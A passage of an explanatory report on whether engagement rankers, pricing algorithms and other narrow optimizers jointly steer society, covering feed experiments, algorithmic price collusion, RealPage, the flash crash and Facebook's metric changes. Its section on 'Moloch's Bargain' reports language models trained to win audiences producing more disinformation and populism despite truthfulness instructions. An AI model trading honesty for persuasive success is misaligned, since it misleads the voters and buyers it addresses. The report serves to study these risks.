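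Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, thought the change in opinions might be a by-product of competition for attention. If so, the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which was more conservative content in the United States in 2023 but might be something else in another country. The Bluesky result gives this some support. But Gauthier and colleagues say the effects may also depend on the platform owner's preferences, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

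### YouTube and the rabbit hole

A more dramatic theory of lasting change is that YouTube's recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole", from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Li and Gao cite an audit by Manoel Ribeiro and others that traced such pathways through the channels YouTube recommended. The pathways show where a viewer could go, but not how many viewers go there or whether they would have found the same videos anyway.

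Later studies that followed viewers generally found less cause for concern. Milli and colleagues summarise several in which people often reached extreme channels through links on other websites or channels they already subscribed to, which suggests that many were looking for such material. Gauthier and colleagues likewise say that research on YouTube's algorithm has found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only content that matches their views.

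Experiments on opinion are consistent with this, at least over short periods. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran what they call naturalistic experiments on an imitation of YouTube and found that deliberately one-sided recommendations did little to polarize viewers. A short test could miss a slow change, and people may behave differently on an imitation than on the platform they use every day.

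The X experiment makes the subscription evidence a little less reassuring. X users chose to follow conservative activists partly because an algorithm had shown them those activists' posts, and some YouTube subscriptions could have begun the same way, even though subscribing looks like a deliberate choice. Still, there is little support for the strong version of the rabbit hole theory, in which recommendations regularly turn ordinary viewers into extremists.

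### Changing one ingredient

Switching to a chronological feed changes the amount of news, entertainment, activism and hostility all at once, and the effects of some of these changes may cancel out. Changing only one of them is a more precise test.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports two parallel experiments run on X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. One increased exposure to posts expressing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes, and the other decreased it. A browser extension intercepted the feeds of 1,256 participants. A language model scored posts for this content, and the extension moved high-scoring posts up or down before participants saw them.

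Both changes shifted people's feelings about the opposing party by about 2.1 points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that ranking can raise affective polarization as well as lower it, and they detected no difference between the parties. The experiment is the clearest evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show that X's usual ranking had raised polarization by that amount, because the researchers chose how far to move the posts.

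*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on a larger scale. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people saw either the usual ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, one of which also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that contradicted stereotypes about either party. The fifth added news from a range of credible outlets.

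Together, the alternatives lowered affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to the 49th percentile. The gap between the two parties on the thermometer shrank by 1.5 points, as participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point drop with the trend in the United States over the past four decades, when the gap grew by an average of about 0.6 points a year, so the effect equals about two and a half years of that trend.

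The effect was statistically significant, but it was one of ten main outcomes, and testing many outcomes makes a chance result more likely. However, the estimates for all five alternatives pointed in the same direction. Participants also became slightly more trusting of other people in general. There was no detectable change in their wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence.

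The experiment's extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones, so many participants probably saw a lot of unaltered material. Responses also fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups.

Stated and revealed preferences differed here as well, though not in the way Milli and colleagues had found. Participants spent about 0.3 minutes a day more on X with the alternative feeds, and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, yet they reported somewhat worse experiences overall, so people may not enjoy a ranking that makes them a little less hostile. The decline came mainly from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes.

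Brady's Bluesky experiment measured people's beliefs about each other. According to Northwestern University, users of the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. They didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Brady said, "Engagement-based ranking shapes the informational environment more reliably than it shapes individual actions," though the result covers only two months.

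Even if nobody's own views change, someone who wrongly believes that most people accept toxic posts may be less willing to object to them. But the experiment didn't test this, and the lack of any change in behaviour is some evidence against it.

### From users to a society

The X result allows a rough estimate of the direct effect on American adults as a whole, which none of these experiments measured. Belén Laspra, another expert who commented on the study, cites a survey in which about 21% of American adults said they used X. If 76% of those users have the algorithmic feed, as in the experiment, and it has moved each of them by 0.12 standard deviations, then the average American adult has moved by 0.21 × 0.76 × 0.12, or about 0.02 standard deviations. This is probably an overestimate, because the participants used X more than most of its users do, and the Democrats among them barely moved.

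An effect of that size could matter in a very close election, but it is far from a loss of control over a society's direction. If feeds have had a much larger effect, it must have been indirect.

Ranked feeds could plausibly affect a whole country's politics. Laspra notes that journalists and politicians are very active on X and carry what happens there into newspapers and parliaments. Writers may also learn which posts the ranker promotes and produce more like them. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't detect these effects, because the comparison group lives in the same country and reads the same politicians. If ten years of ranked feeds had made politicians twice as angry, both groups would see the angrier politicians, and the experiment would find no difference. Milli and Stray both raise this problem, and Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking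 for everybody would have a larger effect than they measured.

So far, the evidence for such wider effects is mostly theoretical. For instance, the simulations in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) suggest that a chronological feed could make a debate as a whole less segregated, a change that surveys of individual users would not show.

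Ranked feeds also can't have started the rise in affective polarization in the United States, though they may have contributed to it. Affective polarization has been rising for about four decades, and Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016.

Platforms also keep replacing the rankers that researchers test. After the 2023 code release, Musk said X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X*. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a platform can change its algorithm during an experiment without the researchers knowing. Both their experiment and Milli's took place in 2023, before X rebuilt its ranker and cut the weight on replies. The more recent experiments on X also ended before the rebuilt version appeared in January 2026.

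Engagement ranking will probably still promote angry and divisive posts after these changes, since it has done so in different years, on different platforms and with a ranker that researchers built themselves. The evidence that X's own algorithm changes political opinions is weaker. It comes mainly from 1,206 people who had been avoiding the algorithm, and X has since replaced most of that algorithm.

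## Do many separate optimizers add up to a direction?

X's algorithm has probably moved the average American adult's opinions only very slightly. An effect that small could still matter if thousands of other systems, such as news sites, shops and political campaigns, pushed opinions the same way. But they might push in different directions, and their effects might largely cancel out.

### When pushes cancel out

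Suppose 10,000 systems each push some feature of a society, such as how angry its politics are, one unit up or one unit down. If each direction is as random as a separate coin toss, the total will typically end up about 100 units from zero, because it grows only with the square root of the number of systems. But if 60% of the systems push up and the rest push down, the total is 2,000 units up. The total therefore depends mostly on whether the systems lean the same way.

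Several things could push separate optimizers in the same direction. Many publishers might depend on the same feed and so write for the same proxy. Many companies might buy software from one vendor and so share its objectives and mistakes. Companies that hold back might lose to competitors, as in Critch's production web. Systems might also learn to respond to one another.

Competition can also make the optimizers' pushes cancel each other out. Two shops that sell the same thing would both like to charge a high price, but each can win customers by undercutting the other, which keeps prices down. Pricing software is a good test case because the programs belong to rivals and researchers can measure prices precisely.

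### Programs that learned not to undercut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested two simple pricing programs in a simulated market. Each program sold one product and, in every period, chose one of 15 prices ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its only input was the two programs' prices from the previous period.

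The programs used Q-learning, the method behind Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news feed. Each program kept a table of 3,375 estimates of long-run profit, one for each combination of the 225 possible pairs of past prices and the 15 prices it could choose. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly picked the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude or given them information about how the market worked.

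The programs typically earned about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect monopoly would make over ordinary competition. If each firm would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, each program would earn about 142.

High prices don't prove collusion, since both programs might have failed to learn that a price cut would raise profits. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let it return to its learned strategy. The other program cut its own price in the next period. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases returned to their original prices after five to seven periods.

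For example, when both programs had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other dropped its own price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the cut. The program that cut first lost 3–4% of its long-run profit on average. Across all sessions, more than 95% of cuts to the most profitable short-term price failed to increase the program's overall profit. After a small cut, both programs went below the reduced price, which is hard to explain if prices were merely drifting back to their usual level.

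Economists call this pattern punishment, though the programs have no concept of a rival deserving it. An invented example shows how trial and error could produce it. Suppose each program earns 10 per period at the high price. A program that undercuts earns 13 immediately, then 6, 7, 8 and 9 while prices recover. That makes 43 over five periods, compared with 50 for keeping the high price. Each time the program undercuts, the low profits afterward reduce its estimate of the value of undercutting, and eventually it stops.

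A program that counted only the current period would compare 13 with 10 and keep undercutting. The simulations mostly support this. When Calvano and colleagues gave future profits much less weight, the 85% fell to 16%, and much of the remainder could be a rounding effect, because the 15 prices didn't include the exact competitive price. Programs with no memory of past prices also priced almost competitively. A short horizon therefore protects customers here, but a company that chose its software by comparing annual profits might reintroduce the long horizon, as A/B tests can for feeds.

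Adding competitors weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When one firm kept entering and leaving the market at random, the figure fell below 60% and the punishments became mild.

The biggest practical doubt is how long the programs take to learn. In one typical setting they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Prices began to rise well before that, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But much of what a program learns is specific to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the figure dropped from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Real rivals may also use different kinds of software, which could make coordination harder.

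Prices can also rise without punishment, through a shared mistake. Suppose two shops use pricing programs that don't account for the other shop's prices, and both happen to raise prices in the same week. Neither loses many customers to the other, so each program underestimates how much customers care about price. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop software that optimizes badly, but a firm might not notice a mistake that raised its profits.

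Economists still disagree about which kind of high price these simulations produce. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue that it depends on how a program explores, and that programs that try prices at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which let Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) study real competitors in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its prices. They found many such changes around the time the software became available.

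A station might buy the software when it already expects its margins to change, so comparing margins before and after adoption could be misleading. The researchers therefore used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt the software. A headquarters decides for many stations at once, so its choice is less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

An early working paper by Assad reports that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted it and didn't change if only one did. At that rate, a pair of stations earning 8 cents a litre would go on to earn about 10.2 cents, or an extra €1.12 on a 50-litre tank. The percentages could have changed before publication, but a 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues reports the same pattern.

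If the pricing software were just better at forecasting demand, it should have helped stations with no competitors and stations whose rival still set prices by hand. Neither seems to have gained much, so the higher margins probably come from the way rival stations' programs interact. We can't tell from the prices alone whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts, had made the same mistake, or had come from the same supplier.

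### One vendor for many landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to many competing landlords. The federal government and eight states sued it in August 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*, landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and lease terms, and the software used the pooled data to advise each of them. RealPage allegedly held about 80% of the market for such software. It also offered an "auto accept" setting and employed advisers who monitored whether landlords followed the recommendations.

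RealPage says landlords are free to reject its advice. Fox 5 NY's *DoJ accuses RealPage of scheme to help landlords hike rents* reports the government's response that rejecting a price often took several steps, including a conversation with a RealPage adviser.

No one intended the high prices that Calvano's programs reached, but the government alleges that people at RealPage did intend to raise prices. It cites company material that describes the products with the phrase "a rising tide raises all ships", and an executive who explained that rivals' data could turn a $10 increase into a $50 one. A landlord who liked the product called its use of other subscribers' data "classic price fixing". If the allegations are right, the software was a narrow optimizer that people used in a fairly ordinary scheme to raise prices.

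By early November 2026, the lawsuits had produced settlements rather than a verdict on the allegations:

- **Federal government.** A judge approved its settlement with RealPage in May, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage didn't have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.
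- **States.** Several are still suing. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) describes a ruling, made around the start of October, that refused to throw the case out.
- **Renters.** On 15 October a court gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords, who deny wrongdoing. Claims against RealPage and the remaining landlords continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*.
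- **District of Columbia.** A judge cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027, as Monterose (2026) reported in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.
- **New York.** The state passed a law against software that lets landlords fix rents, but a federal court has temporarily blocked part of it. RealPage wants the court to keep the block in place, according to Monterose (2026), in *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

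The renters' settlement divides the money using estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500, that would be $30 to $195 a month. No court has found that landlords overcharged by those amounts.

A shared vendor gives the authorities one place to intervene. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* lists the terms of the federal settlement. RealPage must stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data it trains its models on must be at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms deal with shared data, so they wouldn't prevent separate programs that see only public prices from learning to keep those prices high, as Calvano's did.

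### The flash crash

Interactions between programs can also go wrong much faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Regulators traced the start of the fall to an investment firm that was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

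Volume was a proxy for how easily the market could absorb the sales, and usually a fairly good one. That afternoon, high-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Volume rose without a comparable rise in real buyers, so the selling program sold faster.

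An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied once trading resumed, and soon began to recover. The prices of individual shares stayed erratic for longer, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. US prosecutors also blamed a trader in London who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, so the programs weren't the only cause.

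The crash could happen without any of the programs aiming for it. The selling program would probably have done little harm in a calm market, but it became dangerous because other programs were changing the number it followed.

### Writing for the ranking

Many publishers and politicians depend on the same few social media feeds. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that prompted comments and reshares, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Internal documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained in 2021 describe how publishers and political parties responded. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to produce bad material or lose their audience. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacks on their opponents. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that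 the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%.

Experiments on individual users miss this kind of indirect effect, but the evidence for it is weaker than experimental evidence. That evidence consists of what publishers and political parties told Facebook, and politicians who run negative campaigns have a reason to blame an algorithm. Still, publishers and parties with little else in common reported pressure from the same metric.

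The parties' response also shows why rivals' effects don't always cancel out. If one party gains attention by attacking and its opponent then does the same, both may end up with their original shares of attention, but politics is nastier because both now attack.

### Language models trained to win an audience

Until recently, writers had to work out for themselves what a ranking or an audience rewarded. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when training does this for a language model. (The name comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by Scott Alexander about competitions in which everyone sacrifices something valuable to keep up.)

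The study used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks. The models worked from real source material to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each simulated person read two versions, commented on them and picked one.

One training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other problems. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

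For the method that used comments, a win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
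| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Some of the falsehoods were small. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou also found that populist language in the campaign statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

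The best-known figure from the experiment is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, shown in the first row of the table. The rate nearly tripled but stayed below 5%. In the same task, Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell, so winning an audience doesn't always require more disinformation. El and Zou's summary sets a 4.9% gain in vote share beside 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the disinformation from Qwen. The summary's sales figures also combine two training methods. The "vote share" and "sales" are win rates with a simulated audience, not real votes or purchases.

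When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populism rose again. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. They tested only the sales task on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This suggests the gain in persuasiveness carries over to humans. It doesn't show how humans would react to the false claims, and El and Zou note that real users can use outside knowledge and penalize fabrications.

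The experiment also didn't include two rivals adapting to each other, since each model learned from comparisons of its own drafts. If both candidates trained identical models this way, each model would again win half the time. Voters would still read more populism and disinformation than before, and a candidate who went back to the original model would probably lose some votes. This is an inference from the table, but the same logic applies to the Polish party's negative posts.

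El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, but the company's system rejected the job because of its political content. They met no comparable safeguard on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Direction, speed and persistence

Whether separate optimizers offset each other depends more on who loses when each one gains than on whether they belong to rivals. If a petrol station wins customers by undercutting its neighbour, the neighbour loses sales and has a strong reason to respond. But if both stations raise their margins, drivers bear the loss, and neither station's pricing program measures it. Optimizers are most likely to push in a common direction when the losses fall on people whose interests none of the proxies measures.

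A slow process of this kind that benefits the people who run it may be harder to end than a fast one that alarms them. The flash crash was extremely fast, but everyone could see the price, most traders wanted the fall to stop, and the exchange had a way of stopping it. The first renters sued RealPage in late 2022, and four years later the courts still hadn't decided whether it broke the law. Landlords had a reason to keep using its software if it raised rents, and tenants couldn't know what their rent would otherwise have been.

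These pushes also stay mostly within their own markets. More expensive petrol, higher rents and angrier politics are all unwelcome, but they don't combine to move society in one direction the way 10,000 pushes on one quantity do. They could combine indirectly if one weakened people's ability to deal with the others, for example if angrier politics made it harder to pass a rent law. That link is plausible, but the studies of pricing and persuasion each look at only one market or one kind of message, so we can't tell from them how strong it is.

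## Can people correct the metrics once harm is seen?

A court can order RealPage to change its pricing software, but a platform sets its own ranking metric and is usually the first to learn that something is wrong with it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice when a system goes wrong and redesign it. Christiano expects this to work for a while and then get harder, because the repairs will themselves need trial and error, and therefore another proxy. Facebook's 2018 ranking change is the best-documented test, because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked the company's internal research on it.

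### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. Research had suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. By this account, Facebook was correcting its own metric, accepting less time spent to get closer to the goal that time spent was a proxy for.

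*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, found evidence of another motive for the change in the leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they settled on professionally made video as a likely cause. The change was supposed to both make users better off and bring back their comments, and nobody had to choose between these aims while they seemed compatible.

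Facebook measured its success with a points system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. When BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook about the new system, he cited a BuzzFeed list of things white people say, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. If every comment counted as significant and no share came with text, the list earned 16,000 × 30 + 13,000 × 5 = 545,000 points before multipliers. In many of the comments, people criticized BuzzFeed for writing the list or argued with each other about race.

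Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. Posts from close friends were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But the formula also rewarded reshares, and company researchers found that misinformation and violent material were especially common among them. That summer, many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. By April 2019 its researchers had also heard from the political parties that said the change had pushed them towards negative posts.

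Facebook noticed the problem fairly quickly. The evidence has limits. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic and had its own reasons to complain, and the researchers couldn't know how politicians would have behaved under the old formula. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media. This is true, but the researchers had made the smaller claim that the new formula was making Facebook an angrier place.

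### What Facebook fixed and what it turned down

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, lowering this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

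Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo on the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, well over a year later, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said the drawbacks of engagement metrics had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

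Zuckerberg's condition is close to what Christiano predicted, because it uses the faulty metric to judge fixes to that same metric. Suppose 10% of all MSI points come from angry chains of reshares that users would rather not see. A fix that removes half of these chains lowers the MSI total by 5%, and one that removes them all lowers it by 10%, so the more effective fix scores worse.

Correcting a metric may sometimes not reduce user activity as feared. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported in The Washington Post that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017. Some staff soon saw the danger, and The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes one who expected feeds to show more controversial posts than agreeable ones. A Cato Institute commentary fairly notes in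 Facebook's defence that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the higher weight helped affectionate posts far more. Facebook eventually set the weight on "angry" to zero. According to Merril and Oremus, its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

The obstacle in these cases was an executive's priorities, and the leaked documents don't describe the ranking system itself preventing repairs. But a former employee, James Barnes, gave some support to Christiano's worry about complexity. He told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the 2018 change might backfire. Facebook could still correct particular mistakes once it saw them, but it had to find them by experiment, and it judged the experiments largely by engagement.

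### YouTube's clicks, hours and stars

YouTube has replaced its main metric more than once, as Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, described in a 2021 company post. YouTube at first recommended videos largely by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it adopted watch time, on the theory that viewers soon stop watching a video that has misled them. Views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube kept the new metric.

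Watch time fixed one fault but left others: it favours long videos, and it can't distinguish a viewer who is enjoying the fourth hour from one who can't stop. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watch time". Only a small share of viewers answer, so a model predicts how the rest would have rated the videos. In 2019 YouTube also began to recommend less "borderline" material, which comes close to breaking its rules, such as false medical claims. It later reported a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

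This is good evidence that a company can abandon a metric it has built its business on. But the move from clicks to watch time didn't conflict with revenue for long, since a viewer who stays for ten minutes sees more ads than one who leaves after ten seconds. Surveys are a harder test because satisfied viewers may watch less. YouTube doesn't disclose how it weighs a predicted five-star rating against another hour of viewing, so outsiders can't tell whether survey results can outweigh watch time or only break ties.

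### What keeps a bad metric in place

Revenue is the most obvious reason harmful metrics are hard to correct. Advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020, and advertisers were paying for the attention that ranking by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) helped to hold. A manager who proposes a healthier feed has to weigh a benefit that is hard to measure against a loss that shows up in the next A/B test.

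The loss from correcting a metric looks larger to a company when its rivals might not do the same. In August 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to settle a lawsuit by US states over harm to children. The settlement limits users under 18 to two hours a day by default. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the limit would fall to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreed to similar steps. Meta would also pay more in that case. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, said the plan's success depended on the other platforms following. Meta has an obvious interest in restricting its competitors, but the states evidently thought the concern was real enough to write into the deal. The arrangement resembles the one that Critch's imaginary company boards wanted but couldn't negotiate, with the states acting as the go-between.

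The third reason is that users stay because others do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram in three situations. Each answer determined which offers the student would accept but didn't affect the offer itself, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

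1. The student leaves alone, and everyone else stays. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to do this, and Instagram users wanted $47.
2. The student leaves after the researchers have asked all the other participating students at the university to leave, in return for payment. The averages fell to $39 and $37.
3. All participating students leave together, including the one answering. Now the average user would *pay* for it to happen, $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram.

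About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. The first and third answers together imply how unpleasant it is to be the only one missing. If a campus without the app counts as zero, the averages work out as follows:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| The student uses it, and so do the others | −$24 | −$6 |
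| The student stays off while the others use it | −$79 | −$53 |

A student on TikTok would lose another $55 if they left while others stayed, so staying is sensible even for someone who wishes the app didn't exist. A summary of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that students without accounts would pay $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for them to leave Instagram. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

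Students might have said they would pay simply because they dislike technology companies or people staring at phones. To check this, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which don't make non-users feel as excluded. Students placed a large positive value on keeping the map apps, even when everyone would lose them together.

There are reasons for some caution about these figures. The researchers promised to carry out the mass departure only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching that share at about 45%. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey chose to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually tired of the apps. The experiment also priced the whole app, but students might want to keep TikTok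 if it had a different feed.

The result means that user retention is a poor sign of approval. When an A/B test gives a worse feed to a small, random share of users, their friends are all still on the app, so most of those users will stay however much they dislike it. But if users stay because of each other, a company can also adopt a healthier ranking without losing many accounts. Users may still spend less time on its app, since someone with both TikTok and Instagram can use one less and keep the account. Competition probably restrains a platform less than its executives tend to suggest, though more than it would if people had only one app.

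### Ranking by agreement across a divide

A company that wanted a better metric could try *bridging-based ranking*, a term associated with the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya. It promotes posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Engagement ranking adds up all the reactions, so a post can succeed by delighting one side or infuriating the other. A bridging system gives little credit for approval that comes from only one side.

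X already uses the method, though not to rank its main feed. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X's software explains each rating with a sum:

r = m + a + b + xy

Here r is the rating, m is the average across all ratings, and a is how generous the rater tends to be. The rater's position on the main line of disagreement is x, and the note's position is y. If the two are on the same side, xy is positive and raises the expected rating. The term b is the note's remaining appeal after the software accounts for everyone's politics. X shows a note publicly only if b is high enough.

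An invented example shows how the bridging formula differs from counting votes. Ninety raters are on the left (x = −1) and ten are on the right (x = +1), with m and a set to zero for simplicity. Everyone on the left rates the first note 1 (helpful) and everyone on the right rates it 0, so its average is 0.9. The formula fits these ratings exactly when b = 0.5 and y = −0.5, because the left's ratings are then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the right's are 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A second note gets a 1 from four-fifths of the raters on each side, so its average is 0.8, with b = 0.8 and y = 0. The first note would win a simple vote, but the bridging formula ranks the second well ahead because its b is higher. Adding another thousand left-wing raters who rate the first note 1 wouldn't change its b.

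The software works out the positions from the pattern of past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. It pulls b towards zero for notes with few ratings. A feed could apply the same calculation to posts, but it would have to use signals of approval rather than replies, since a post that insults everybody can get plenty of replies from both sides.

Bridging rewards agreement between opponents, which isn't the same as truth or importance. An accurate report of corruption in one party, for example, may please only the other. A formula that measures disagreement along a single line, such as party, can also miss a conflict within both parties, such as one between landlords and tenants. Agreement can also be slow, and most notes proposed on X never get enough of it to appear. The bridging-style feed that Stray and colleagues tested had only a small effect on polarization.

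### Ranking by what people say they want

The other main candidate is to ask users whether a post was worth their time. A platform can't interrupt everyone after every post, so it would survey a small random sample of users and train a model to predict the answers from the same data it uses to predict likes and replies. It would then add the predicted answer to the score with its own weight.

The photograph and the opinion about parking from the first section show how large this weight would have to be. Under X's August 2026 weights, the photograph scored 0.10 and the parking post 0.22. Suppose 70% of users would say the photograph was worth their time, but only 30% would say so of the parking post. With a weight of w on this answer, the scores become 0.10 + 0.7w and 0.22 + 0.3w. Any weight above 0.3 puts the photograph first, and X already gives a like a weight of 0.5. A survey term can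 have a lot of influence at a modest weight because people are much more likely to approve of a post if asked than to react to it.

The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and had trained a model to predict the "bad" answers. Demoting posts that the model predicted users would call bad made objectionable material less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion, and the company approved it after finding that it didn't reduce the number of visits.

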